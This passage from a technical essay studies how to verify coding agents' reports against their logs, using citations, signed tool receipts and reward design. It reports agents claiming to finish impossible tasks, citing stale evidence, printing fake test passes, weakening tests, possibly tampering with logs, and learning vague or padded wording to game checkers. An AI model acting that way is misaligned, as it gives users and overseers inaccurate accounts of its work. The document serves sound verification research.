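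### Words of order and result

With the index in place, many phrases become filters over the event number, the command and the outcome.

| Words in the report | Filter |
|---|---|
| "the first run" | the lowest number among the runs that fit |
| "the last run" | the highest number among the runs that fit |
| "the rerun" | a run whose test has already run at least once |
| "the earlier error" | errors before the event that the sentence is about, or before the report if it is about none |
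| "the failure" | runs that failed, preferring one that no later run has cleared |
| "now passes" | tests that did not pass at some earlier point |

The checker may use a result word as a filter only when the word helps describe what the agent is referring to. In "the failing test is unrelated to my change", "failing" identifies the test. In "that test passes now", "passes" is the agent's claim about the test, so the checker can't use it to choose one.

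The word "now" is a useful exception. It presupposes that the test did not pass before, and the checker can use that without assuming that the test currently passes. If the agent had also run a third test that passed every time, "now" would be evidence that the mention refers to a different test, though not proof, because people also write "now" out of habit.

Here are the filters on the session's two difficult mentions.

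| Filter | "That test passes now" | "The earlier error is gone" |
|---|---|---|
| kind of thing | client test (e1, e4); server test (e2) | KeyError (e1); ConnectionRefusedError (e2) |
| order | "now" removes neither, because both tests failed at first | "earlier" removes neither, because both errors came before the report |
| result | "passes" is the claim, so it removes nothing | "is gone" is the claim, so it removes nothing |
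| what is left | two tests | two errors |

The agent didn't write "the last run", so its wording doesn't support a rule that prefers the latest run, which would pick the client test. The same preference for recent events led an earlier checker to config/prod.yaml.

Because the agent joined the two claims with "and", the error most likely came from the test it had just mentioned, so the filters leave two readings. If the agent meant the client test, e4 supports both claims, and if it meant the server test, nothing supports either. The trajectory doesn't show which test it meant.

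### What caused the words and what supports them

The order of events doesn't show that one caused another. The client test passed right after the agent added the timeout, but the timeout may not be why it passed. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes an execution-provenance graph, a map of an agent's run in which typed links connect the units. Each unit has a time, but two neighbouring steps are linked only if something other than their order establishes a connection.

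The survey distinguishes evidence units, whose content can be compared with other content, from execution units, which have an actor and a time interval. A typical log stores a command and its output in one record, which the graph splits into a tool call and a tool output.

Nine relations connect the units, in four families that differ in how one establishes them.

| Family | Relations | How to establish it | Example from the session |
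|---|---|---|---|
| procedure | use, generate, update | mostly by reading the log | the call in e4 generated an output |
| cause | trigger, depend on | usually by removing or changing something and running again | the pass in e4 depended on the new timeout |
| origin of content | derive | by comparing the two contents | the agent took "passes" from the output of e4 |
| support | support, contradict, invalidate | by reading both contents, and for "invalidate" also their times and authority | the output of e4 supports "the client test passes" |

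The log proves only the example in the top row. To show that the client test depended on the timeout, someone would have to remove the setting and run the test again.

A tool output can easily influence a claim without supporting it. Wang and colleagues describe a case where an output changes an agent's decision but doesn't justify its final claim. The correct graph then records that the agent used the output and that its action depended on it, but records no support. The same happened in the "deployed and healthy" report, where the healthy result from an older commit influenced the claim but didn't support it.

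A checker can use both relations if it keeps them separate. It can use what influenced a sentence as a clue to what the agent meant when linking a mention, then base its verdict on what supports the sentence. The clue can mislead, since the agent in the deployment case meant the new commit but relied on evidence about the old one. Influence is also hard to establish, because a log can show that an output was in the model's context when it wrote its report, but so was nearly everything else in the trajectory.

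In the survey by Wang and colleagues, each link records whether the system logged it, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it. The links in a report checker are never logged by the system. Wang and colleagues warn against reporting one accuracy figure for a graph that mixes these kinds, because many easy logged links would hide errors in the inferred ones. None of the benchmarks they catalogue evaluates the whole chain from tool call to supported claim.

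### How well can a model find the right step?

Several systems link claims or errors to particular steps, and their developers measured how often the links are correct. None of these systems resolves vague phrases in an agent's report, but the measurements cover the linking that comes after.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, train agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Their training questions come with a list of facts that one needs for the answer, such as "The film *Lincoln* was released in 2012". After each run, a language model reads the list and the numbered passages that the agent retrieved, and it names the earliest passage that states each fact. A program then traces the passage to the turn in which the agent found it. For a fact *c*,

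$$\phi(c) = \min\{t : \text{a passage from turn } t \text{ supports } c\}$$

Each turn's reward is the share of the required facts that it was the first to support, so an agent gets no extra reward for finding the same fact again.

Human annotators checked the model on 67 facts from ten runs. It correctly judged whether the agent had found support in 91.0% of cases, and it identified the first supporting passage with 94.0% accuracy. With so few facts, sampling error alone means the true rate for the first figure could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. The task was also easier than checking a report, because the facts named their subjects in full instead of using phrases like "that film".

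A report checker shouldn't copy the rule of taking the earliest support, because a test result can change while an agent works, unlike a film's release date. If a test passes in the third step and an edit breaks it in the eighth, the earliest support for "the test passes" is out of date. The checker should find the latest run relevant to the claim, whatever its result, and then read the outcome. If it looked for the latest run that supports the claim, it would skip the failure and use the pass from the third step.

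Jia and colleagues tested something closer to a long agent log. They used 117 traces of research agents in which human annotators had already marked the errors, and divided the evaluation among specialised judges, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge looked for one kind of problem, such as a badly made tool call, and had to cite the number of the step where it occurred. In one example from a judge's instructions, an agent planned to verify a statistic about women in computer science by searching, but answered with it from memory instead. No step contains that search, so the judge has to point to the sentence where the agent used the unverified statistic.

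On the 59 held-out test traces, the judges together detected 267 of 281 errors (95.0%) and cited the right step for 241 (85.8%). The gap was much wider for some judges. The tool-call judge detected 96.9% of the errors in its area but located only 40.6%.

| | Errors noticed | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| All the specialised judges together | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| One general judge | about 54% | 31% |
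| The same judge, with a description of the agent system | 54.8% | 49.1% |

Describing how the system's agents divide the work barely helped the general judge notice errors, but it helped the judge locate far more of them. A checker might benefit in the same way from a short explanation of how its log is organised. These figures are generous, though. People decided whether a judge had noticed an error, and when Jia and colleagues used a stricter automatic grader instead, the share of tool-call errors noticed fell from 96.9% to 78.6% with the same instructions. The judges also flagged problems that the original annotators had not marked, and some of these turned out to be real errors.

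### Does this run verify the finished work?

The common claim "I verified the fix" needs to be linked to a check that the agent ran after finishing the work. Luo, Wei and colleagues built a procedure for finding such checks. They ran ten models on 89 tasks in a command-line environment, three times each. For every run, three language models separately identified the tool call that first completed a solution, then judged whether the agent had checked that solution afterwards and what the result was. Only checks that gathered outside evidence counted, such as running a program or inspecting a file, so announcing that the work was finished did not count. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to the completing call in a fresh environment and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

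Naming the exact call was harder than describing what followed. All three models agreed on which call completed the solution in 74.3% of the runs, and on the check and its result in 85.2%. The researchers also corrected the labels for 20 runs by hand. Compared with those labels, the models were right 87% of the time about whether there was a complete solution, 83% about whether the agent checked it, and 77% about what the check showed. Most disagreements didn't affect the final labels, because two of the three models matched in 96% of the runs.

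The agents checked their work in 99.5% of the runs with a complete solution, so "I verified it" would almost always be true of them and almost uninformative. Only about 32% of the first complete solutions were right. Among those whose check showed no error, about 52% were right, ranging from 30% to 67% across models. The checks were more reliable when they failed, since about 93% of the solutions with a reported error were wrong. A checker can link "the tests pass" to a real, recent, passing run and correctly return "supported", and the work may still be wrong. The same run is much weaker evidence for "the bug is fixed".

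Luo, Wei and colleagues place the dividing line at the first complete solution because they want to study how agents repair their mistakes. A report checker would need to place it later, because a report describes the version that the agent delivered. A check counts only if it came after the last change that could affect its result. In the proof example, the compiler rejected the agent's first version and accepted the rewrite, so only the second compilation can support "I verified the proof". If the agent had edited the file again after that, neither compilation could support the claim.

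Chen and colleagues use rules instead of a model for the same task. They blocked otherwise solvable repair tasks in twelve ways, for example by making the source code read-only. For each way, they wrote a card listing the evidence an agent needs before it can conclude that it is stuck. A program compares every tool call and its output with the card. When the code is read-only, a refused edit counts only as first contact with the problem. The evidence is sufficient once the agent has also looked up who owns the files or been refused when trying to change their permissions. The program also checks whether the final report names the fault and cites feedback that appeared in the same run.

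When agents faced blockers that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected sufficient evidence, but 33.5% still continued until they ran out of steps. When the researchers gave the agents a form for requesting help, the agents nearly always named the blocker, but 35.7% of the forms only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified, according to another model's assessment.

Rules like these are easy to inspect and give the same answer every time. They work because the researchers created the fault and knew in advance what traces it would leave. A checker doesn't know what traces to expect for an arbitrary claim, but a few kinds of claim are common enough to justify their own cards. The card for "the test passes" could require a run that includes the named test, a recorded pass for that test, and no edits to the code or its settings after that run. A program could fill in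 every line of that card from the index, as long as the checker knows which test the agent meant.

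## Does it help if the agent cites its evidence by identifier?

Once a checker knows which test the agent meant by "the test passes", an ordinary program can do most of the checking. It therefore makes sense to have the agent identify the test. After each claim, the agent can cite a file path and line, the number of the event that shows the result, or the identifier of a stored record of that event. The checker can then look up the reference instead of guessing.

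An agent can only cite an identifier it has seen, so the runtime (the program that carries out the agent's tool calls) has to print one with each output. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* recommends an identifier that combines the number of the tool call with the number of the item it returned.

### The example report with citations

In the session with the two retry tests, the agent reported, "I added the timeout to the config. That test passes now, and the earlier error is gone." Suppose the runtime numbers the events and instructs the agent to name every artifact and cite an event for every claim. An agent that meant the client test would write something like this:

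"I added the timeout to config/test.yaml (e3). tests/client/test_retry.py passes now (e4). The KeyError that this test raised before the change (e1) is gone (e4)."

The checker has no phrase left to resolve, and the trajectory supports all three claims. The claim about the error cites two events because the checker needs both the run that raised the error and a later run of the same test without the error. The user, who asked about the server test, can also see that the report never mentions that test.

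An agent that believed it had fixed the server test would have to write "tests/server/test_retry.py passes now" and then cite something.

| Event cited | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| e4 | a passing run, but of the client test |
| e2 | a run of the server test, but it failed |
| none | a claim without evidence, and no passing run of the server test anywhere in the trajectory |

Any of these exposes the problem without a model having to decide what "that test" means. The verdict is "contradicted" if the checker relies on the failure in e2, or "undecided" if it treats e2 as out of date because of the edit in e3.

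A citation is much less useful if the claim doesn't name its subject. In "That test passes now (e4)", the identifier shows which run the agent relied on, but the user will still think of the server test. If the checker used the citation to decide which test was meant, it would return "supported" for a misleading sentence. The agent that reported production as "deployed and healthy" would probably have cited the healthy result in good faith, even though that result came from an older commit. Each claim therefore needs one entry for its subject and another for its evidence, so that the checker can compare them.

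Some claims have no single event to cite. If the agent writes "I didn't change the production settings", the evidence is that none of the five events edits config/prod.yaml, and a program has to check the whole trajectory to confirm that. For "all tests pass", citing the run helps, because a program can look up e4 and find that it ran only one test file.

### What coding agents cite in practice

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cited its evidence from the start. The appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) prints the standing instructions for codex-1, the model that first powered it. If the model read files or ran commands, it had to add citations to its final response in one of two formats:

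- For a file, it gave the path from the root of the repository and the line numbers.
- For terminal output, it gave the identifier of a chunk of output and the line numbers within that chunk.

The cited lines had to be "directly relevant to the word or clause before the citation". In a report on a pull request, file citations belonged in the summary of changes and terminal citations in the testing section. A path from the root would have distinguished the two copies of test_retry.py. But a file citation in this format doesn't include a version, so citing a line of config/test.yaml could show that the timeout is there, but not when it was added or whether the agent added it.

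OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the citations as a trained behaviour, with links to the files the agent had modified and the commands it had run. OpenAI trained this behaviour because, in early tests, Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. After training, the share of synthetic tasks on which it correctly admitted that it couldn't finish rose from 0.15 to 0.85. That figure measures admissions of failure, and neither document reports how often the citations were correct.

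OpenAI has since replaced codex-1, and its newer guide is more cautious about line numbers. The guide recommends citing a block of text in most systems, because line ranges are harder for the model. It advises having the model write a stable identifier and the developer's software work out the exact lines. Unfamiliar formats also cause more errors, especially when the model does little reasoning or needs most of its reasoning for the task itself. The guide is mainly about answers drawn from documents, but an agent at the end of a long debugging session is in a similar position. By this advice, the agent should write "e4" and let a parser find the line that reports the pass.

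Other guidance in 2026 has looser requirements for evidence. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to have it show the test output, a command and its output, or a screenshot, arguing that reviewing this evidence is faster than repeating the check. Anthropic's training material for organisations describes the evidence as literal output that Claude pasted from a tool it ran. In an unofficial copy of instructions for the command-line version of Codex, published by Tech Dev Notes, the agent is told to give file and line references when it reviews code.

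If the agent pastes output instead of citing an identifier, a program can search the trajectory for that text and recover the event number if only one event matches. The search fails for a line as short as "1 passed", which both retry tests could print. It also fails if the agent shortened the output before pasting it.

### Receipts made by the runtime

An agent can also cite an event that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that guards against this with records the agent can't forge.

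1. The runtime carries out each tool call and writes a receipt. It contains an identifier, the name of the tool, the time, the number of results, a few facts taken from the output, and hashes of the input and output. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it changes if the text does.)
2. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The model receives the output with the receipt's identifier. After its answer, it lists each claim with the receipt behind it and the kind of source, such as direct output, inference, or an absence of results.
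4. A checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded counts and facts.

The kinds of source come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified ways of knowing. A checker has to test each kind differently. The claim "No emails matched" needs a receipt that recorded zero results, while the inference "Alice seems worried" needs only a receipt showing that there were emails from Alice.

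Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages. A third were clean, and Basu planted one of six errors in each of the others, using each error in 200 scenarios.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| a wrong fact from a real output | 89.1% |
| a wrong count | 87.6% |
| an inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
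| a web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system also raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. These are good results for a check that adds about 12 milliseconds, but they come from a single author, and planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. For example, changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" creates the kind of mismatch that the receipt is designed to reveal. The paper also gives an overall rate of 91%, although the six rates average 87% and the groups are the same size.

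None of the six errors is a claim that cites a real receipt for the wrong thing, such as "tests/server/test_retry.py passes now (e4)". The checker might catch such a claim if the runtime had stored the path among the receipt's facts.

In the printed design, the signature covers the identifier, the tool, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts, although Basu writes that a changed count would invalidate the signature. A developer who borrows the design should sign those fields too, or have the checker recompute them from the stored output.

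### Tying the claim to one run and one version

A valid receipt can end up attached to the wrong sentence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a citation and a log can both be sound while nothing shows that they belong together. Their receipts fix four things at once.

| Part of the receipt | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| the event, the text field, and the first and last characters of the claim | the exact words that the agent wrote |
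| the source, the position in it, a quotation and a hash | the exact words that the claim rests on |
| a hash of all events in order, up to the answer | the run |
| the version of the source and whether the agent had access to it | the state of the source at the time |

A final hash covers all of these, so nobody can move one part to another receipt without breaking the match. To test this, Hu and colleagues took valid receipts and changed one connection at a time, for example by substituting another claim, another run or an older version of the source. The verifier caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. They then tested simpler records against the same kinds of substitution.

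| What the system stores | Moved claim | Swapped evidence | Swapped run | Swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
| log only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| citation and log, kept separately | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| the same, with a shared run number | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| joint receipt | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

Keeping both a citation and a log, as most developers would think to do, caught only 18% of the moved claims. A shared run number helped a great deal with swapped runs. Such a number is useful when several agents work on one task, because each may use the identifier e4 for its own evidence, and an agent that combines their reports can easily attach a number to the wrong run.

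But these substitutions simulate someone who alters the records after the run. A checker of ordinary reports worries more about errors that the agent makes while writing. If the agent wrongly writes that the server test passes and cites e4, the receipt will record that sentence, that event and that run, and every hash will match. The figure of 1,275 out of 1,280 therefore has little to do with how often a checker would catch a false report.

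### Integrity and support

Hu and colleagues keep these two matters apart. A receipt has integrity if the claim, source, run and version are the ones the system recorded. The source supports the claim if what it contains makes the claim true, and the system judges that separately. They write the integrity check as five conditions that must all hold:

$$V_{\text{int}} = V_{\text{emit}} \wedge V_{\text{source}} \wedge V_{\text{trace}} \wedge V_{\text{joint}} \wedge V_{\text{state}}$$

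The conditions cover the claim's position, the source text, the order of events, the combined hash and the source's version, but none depends on what the claim means. In one test, researchers altered 16 valid receipts in nine ways each, and the system rejected all 144 altered receipts. When they instead used a claim that shared words with the source but wasn't supported by it, the system accepted it all 16 times.

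It did so because the simplest support check only counts words. Let *T*(*c*) be the set of words in the claim and *T*(*s*) the set of words in the source. The check accepts the claim if the source contains it as a phrase, or if

$$\frac{|T(c) \cap T(s)|}{|T(c)|} \geq 0.5$$

An agent might claim "tests/server/test_retry.py passes now" and cite e4, whose output reads "tests/client/test_retry.py 1 passed". Under the paper's rules for splitting text, the claim has six words: tests, server, test_retry, py, passes and now. Three of them (tests, test_retry and py) are in the output, so the share is exactly 0.5 and the check accepts a run of the client test as proof about the server test. Word counting is a particularly poor fit for trajectories because paths in a repository share most of their parts.

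On 20 handpicked cases, the word check accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims, a false acceptance rate of 0.73. Hu and colleagues then added a guard that requires every number, name and date in the claim to occur in the source, and rejects claims that use the opposite of a word in the source, such as "opened" for "closed". The guard accepted none of the 11, but they had set it up using those same cases. The better test used 384 new pairs of claims and passages, which two people labelled without seeing the system's results.

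| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| valid receipt only | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| shared words | 32.3% | 88.5% |
| shared words and the guard | 7.3% | 85.4% |
| a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another | 14.6% | 87.0% |
| a general language model as judge | 12.0% | 88.5% |

A checker that only confirmed the receipt was valid would therefore have accepted almost every unsupported claim. The guard looks promising for agent reports. It requires every name in the claim to occur in the evidence, so it would reject e4 as proof about the server test, provided it treats a path as a name. But Hu and colleagues worked with passages from documents, not coding sessions. In a coding session, the evidence would have to include the command as well as its output, because some test programs print only how many tests passed.

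For a claim about a test, a checker could put the cited event through these steps:

1. Look up whether the event exists in this run.
2. Compare the artifact and version named in the sentence with those in the event.
3. Look for later changes that could affect the result.
4. Read whether the output shows what the sentence claims.
5. Look for other runs of the same test that ended differently.

The second step catches the wrong retry test, and it catches the "deployed and healthy" claim if the event records the commit. The last step is necessary because the agent chooses which evidence to cite, so if a test is unreliable, it could cite the one run that passed.

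Citations also fail to prevent some misattributions. The agent that edited the Settings list when the user had asked about a card would have correctly cited the path and lines it edited. To reject the claim, a checker would still need to know that a different file draws the card. But it could then compare the two paths, whereas the original report gave only a description.

### When the citation is missing

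Models don't always add the tags. In Basu's experiments, about 92% of Claude's responses included them, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models. Basu treats a response without tags as having no evidence, which is cautious but means a true report without tags counts as unsupported. These models are old, and newer ones may well comply more often. The agents in the experiments were also answering short requests, not writing up hours of work.

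The error model from earlier gives a rough idea of what partial compliance is worth. In that model, a checker that linked 90% of mentions correctly rejected at least one claim in about 52% of honest ten-claim reports. Suppose that 88% of reports have citations, that 98% of those citations identify the right artifact (an invented figure), and that the checker guesses as before in the remaining reports. The share of honest reports with a rejected claim is then

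$$0.88\,(1 - 0.986^{10}) + 0.12\,(1 - 0.93^{10}) \approx 0.18$$

The result is 19% at 85% compliance and 16% at 92%, so the idea can still work when compliance is incomplete. The 98% figure matters more, and nobody appears to have measured it for agent reports.

The calculation assumes that citations go missing at random. An agent is probably more likely to leave one out when it has nothing good to cite, and a checker that then searches for support may well find some in the wrong place. A missing citation is a reason to be stricter about linking the claim to evidence, but it doesn't prove the claim is false.

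### Keeping the report readable

A report full of event numbers and line ranges is unpleasant to read, and a user who never sees the log can't do much with "e4". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that after a long task the final answer may contain shorthand that the model used while reasoning or picked up from other agents. It advises developers to tell the model to leave out shorthand from tool calls and to write an answer that makes sense to someone who has seen nothing else, which would rule out bare event numbers.

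The usual solution is for the agent to write prose for the reader and put the identifiers in markers that software can recognise. OpenAI's guide includes a short program that extracts the markers, records where each one stood in the text, and removes them before the user sees the answer. An interface can turn them into links instead, as Codex did. The program verifies only that an identifier has the right form, so a checker still has to look up whether it exists.

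The prose has to stay precise even when the links are hidden. If the visible sentence reads "That test passes now" and only the hidden layer names the client test, the checker can identify the test but the user can't. The agent should write "the client's retry test" in the sentence and put the event number in the marker. The checker should then compare the sentence with the marker, because people will act on the visible words.

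Receipts add little overhead. Hu and colleagues found that creating and verifying them took less than a millisecond per run. Agents succeeded on 71.1% of tasks when they issued a receipt for the final answer and on 71.4% when they issued none. Repeating a whole run to confirm it took about 17 seconds. Repeating a coding session would take far longer and would often give a different result.

### Who keeps the record

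These methods all depend on a recorder that the agent can't influence. Basu keeps the signing key from the model, and Hu and colleagues assume that the runtime and its logger are honest. They hash the history only after the agent has answered, so the hash can reveal later changes but can't show that the record was right to begin with. Trusting the recorder is a serious assumption for coding agents, which usually have a shell and may be able to read or change the log or the key if it is on the same machine under the same account.

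An agent could run a command that just prints "1 passed" and get a genuine receipt for it, so a checker has to read the command as well as the result. The agent could also weaken the test until it passes. Anthropic's material for organisations mentions blocking edits to test files during a fix, which a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point) can enforce.

Some evidence can come from outside the agent. Claude Code can run the user's own check when the agent tries to finish and keep it working until the check passes, although Anthropic notes that the program gives up after eight blocked attempts in a row. OpenAI keeps separate logs of what Codex does in its own deployment so that it can audit the agent afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent's report can only mark an attempt as ready for checking, and the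 work counts as complete only when something other than the agent has observed the evidence. It also ties each result to the versions of the artifact and the checking program, and to the environment the program ran in. Such a record would have shown the user in the example session that the server's retry test still had no passing run, whatever the agent meant by "that test".

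## What should training do with a reference that cannot be resolved?

A person who reads "undecided" beside a claim can open the log or ask the agent a question. A training run has to give every report a score, so its designer must decide how to score a claim when the checker can't tell which file, command or log entry it refers to. That decision also affects how agents write, because training reinforces whichever wording scores best.

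Several candidates may remain after the checker has used the report, the user's request and the log to rule out what it can. The checker can then pick the most likely one, credit the claim if any candidate supports it, or credit it only if they all do. It can also leave the claim unscored, penalise the vague wording, or ask the agent which artifact it meant.

### Six candidates, one of them intended

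Suppose an agent runs six tests and writes "that test passes now", meaning one of them, but nothing shows which. Assume that each of the other five passed with probability 0.3, independently of the rest, and that the checker always reads test results correctly.

A generous rule credits the claim if any candidate supports it. A false claim then earns credit whenever at least one of the five unintended tests passed:

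$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A strict rule credits the claim only if every candidate supports it. A true claim then earns credit only if all five of the other tests passed too:

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

The generous rule therefore passes about 83% of false vague claims, and the strict rule passes about 0.24% of true ones. If the agent writes the test's path, only one candidate remains, so neither error can occur.

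A checker that picks the most likely candidate follows the earlier model of single wrong links. If it picks the right test with probability *a*, it credits a true claim with probability *a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) and a false claim with probability 0.3(1 − *a*).

| How the checker treats the mention | Credit for true claims | Credit for false claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks one of the six at random | 41.7% | 25.0% | 16.7 points |
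| picks the right one nine times in ten | 93.0% | 3.0% | 90.0 points |
| generous: any candidate is enough | 100% | 83.2% | 16.8 points |
| strict: all candidates must agree | 0.24% | 0% | 0.24 points |
| the agent names the test | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

By this measure the generous rule is no better than picking a test at random.

These figures assume that test results are independent, but tests in one repository tend to pass or fail together. If the other five always did, the generous rule would accept 30% of false claims and the strict rule 30% of true ones. The generous rule does far worse in a log where most runs passed. If each run independently had a 0.8 probability of passing, the rule would accept 99.97% of false claims.

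An agent can also increase the number of candidates by doing more runs before it reports. With ten tests instead of six, the generous rule passes 96% of false claims, so each extra run makes a vague sentence more likely to pass. *CoRe* (2026) describes a similar problem in a video search engine, where a model trained to rewrite search queries learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model that scored it slightly favoured queries with broader keyword coverage, so naming more possibilities raised the score.

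A claim that names its test always earns credit if it is true and never does if it is false, so a rule encourages vague wording when a vague claim would do better. Under the generous rule, an agent loses nothing by being vague when it is right and usually gains when it is wrong. A checker that picks the most likely candidate still gives a vague false claim some chance of credit, and it trains agents to write whatever makes the checker pick a passing test. Only the strict rule never rewards vagueness about a false claim. It almost always treats true vague claims unfairly, but an agent can avoid this by writing the path.

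### Unscored claims as a refuge

Leaving the claim unscored seems fairer. The checker gives a verdict only when all the candidates agree, so in the example its verdicts are never wrong. It supports 0.24% of true vague claims, contradicts 16.8% of false ones (those for which all six tests failed), and leaves the rest undecided. Claimify drops any sentence whose meaning readers would dispute, which leaves even more unscored.

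But the agent decides which claims are vague. Suppose a report makes eight true claims and two false ones, and its score is the share of decided claims that the checker supports. If the agent names every artifact, it scores 80%. If it does the same work but names artifacts only in its true claims, both false claims stay undecided about 69% of the time, and the report then scores 100%.

Let a supported claim earn 1, a contradicted claim −1 and an undecided claim *u*. Then, compared with naming the test:

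- vague wording gains 0.83(1 + *u*) on a false claim
- vague wording loses 0.998(1 − *u*) on a true claim

With *u* = 0, an agent gains 0.83 by leaving the reference unresolvable on a false claim, nearly as much as the 1 it loses by doing so on a true claim. Unresolvable references stop protecting false claims only at *u* = −1, where an undecided claim scores the same as a contradicted one. The checker can still show a user "undecided", without accusing the agent of a falsehood, while sending the training algorithm the lower number. A designer has less reason to use the lower number when comparing finished models, because the comparison doesn't train the agents to write the path.

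An agent could also leave out a claim it expects to be false. With *u* = 0, leaving it out earns 0 and stating it vaguely earns −0.17 on average, so leaving it out is slightly better. The vague claim earns more if the reward also includes a bonus of more than 0.17 for reporting on what the user asked for. Designers have good reason to add such a bonus, because agents trained only to avoid errors tend to say less.

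The same gap can open in rewards that rely on citations. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents with a reward that has one part for the right decision (*D*, either 0 or 1) and another for reasons that match the evidence they cite (*F*, between 0 and 1):

$$R = -1 + (2-\eta)D + \eta F$$

With the default η of 0.5, the citations account for a quarter of the range. Because *F* is an average over the agent's reasons, anyone who applies the formula to reports has to count a reason without a citation as zero. Otherwise, an agent could raise its average by citing evidence only where the evidence is good.

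Leaving examples out of training is much safer when the agent can't influence which ones are left out. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a judge to find coding tasks with unclear instructions, or with tests that don't match the instructions, and removes them before training. Training on the filtered tasks gave consistent gains. A designer could similarly discard tasks in which the user's request is ambiguous, because the agent doesn't write the request.

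### Charging for vague words

A designer might instead subtract a fixed amount for each vague mention. With *u* = 0, the charge must exceed 0.83 to make a vague false claim worse than a named one, so it has to be nearly as large as the penalty for a falsehood. If it applied to every vague phrase, "the config" would incur it too, even though the log settles that mention. The agent from the two-config session would soon write something like this:

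"I added timeout: 30 to config/test.yaml. tests/client/test_retry.py now passes, and its output no longer contains KeyError 'timeout'."

Every reference is exact, and few people would want to read a page of it.

The agent can also avoid the penalty by making fewer claims. The evidence comes from image captions and long answers to questions. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tested a reward that penalised unsupported content but not omissions. In a small Qwen model, the score for faithfulness to sources rose from 0.214 to 0.412, while coverage of the expected content fell from 0.459 to 0.334. In another model, the answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

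If the reward grows with the number of supported claims, agents can pad their answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one reward of this type gave a true but irrelevant claim as much credit as a relevant one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded only the share of claims that were correct. That share rose by 24.7 points, but judges preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised that to 54.4%. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a small constant for every claim, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is likely enough to be true. In a coding report, the easiest padding would be true sentences that name an exact artifact but don't help the reader, such as "I opened config/prod.yaml".

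*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closest to a workable charge. It trains a model to caption images and treats hedging as an error when the image supports a definite statement. It also reduces the reward *R* for phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B", but only after the caption has used up an allowance:

$$R' = R\,e^{-ch}, \qquad h = \max(0,\, m - q)$$

A caption with *m* hedging phrases may use *q* of them without a penalty, where *q* depends on the caption's length. Only the excess, *h*, lowers the reward, and *c* sets how steeply. For a report, a designer could penalize only mentions that remain unresolved after the checker has read the request and the log, such as "that test" but not "the config". A fixed allowance for unresolved mentions would be a mistake, since the agent could use it for its false claims.

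### Random and systematic linking errors

No published experiment appears to have varied the rule for unresolved references during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in reinforcement learning verifiers, the programs or models that score answers. It found that researchers had audited the checking of agents' work but had not yet studied how that checking affects training. The evidence therefore comes mostly from mathematics and short programs, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

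Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose two reports describe the same failed fix. The one that names the server test scores 0, and the one that uses "that test" scores 1 under the generous rule. GRPO then makes the vague wording more likely.

Random errors do less harm. An error is random if it doesn't depend on anything in the answer except whether the answer is right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case using Youden's index, which is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts:

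$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The last column of the table gives *J* for the six candidates. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks whenever *J* is positive, though more slowly when *J* is lower, and wrong answers take over if *J* is negative. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. By this account, a linker that picks the right artifact nine times in ten has a *J* of 0.9 and would slow training only a little, if its mistakes are random.

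Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got similar results when they trained a model of 8 billion parameters on short programming problems. When they reversed the scores of randomly chosen groups, the average result stayed within one point of the clean run at rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than those gaps. At the 20% rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing individual scores at a rate of 10% did more harm than reversing whole groups.

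The comparison matters for linking because a repository's layout affects every report on a task. If all the reports in a group used the same phrase, a wrong link would distort the whole group's rewards. But if some reports name the file and others write "the config", the wrong link affects only the vague ones, and the difference in reward teaches the agent about wording. Plesner and colleagues point out that their controlled errors don't model a verifier's persistent blind spots, and a linking rule that always treats vague phrases the same way creates such a blind spot.

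In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested persistent errors by training models on sums with decimals and building one error at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier.

| Built-in error | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| reverses some scores at random | slower learning, similar final performance |
| rejects correct answers that use a common format | slower learning, similar final performance |
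| rejects correct answers written in English | a longer delay, until the model found ways round the rule |
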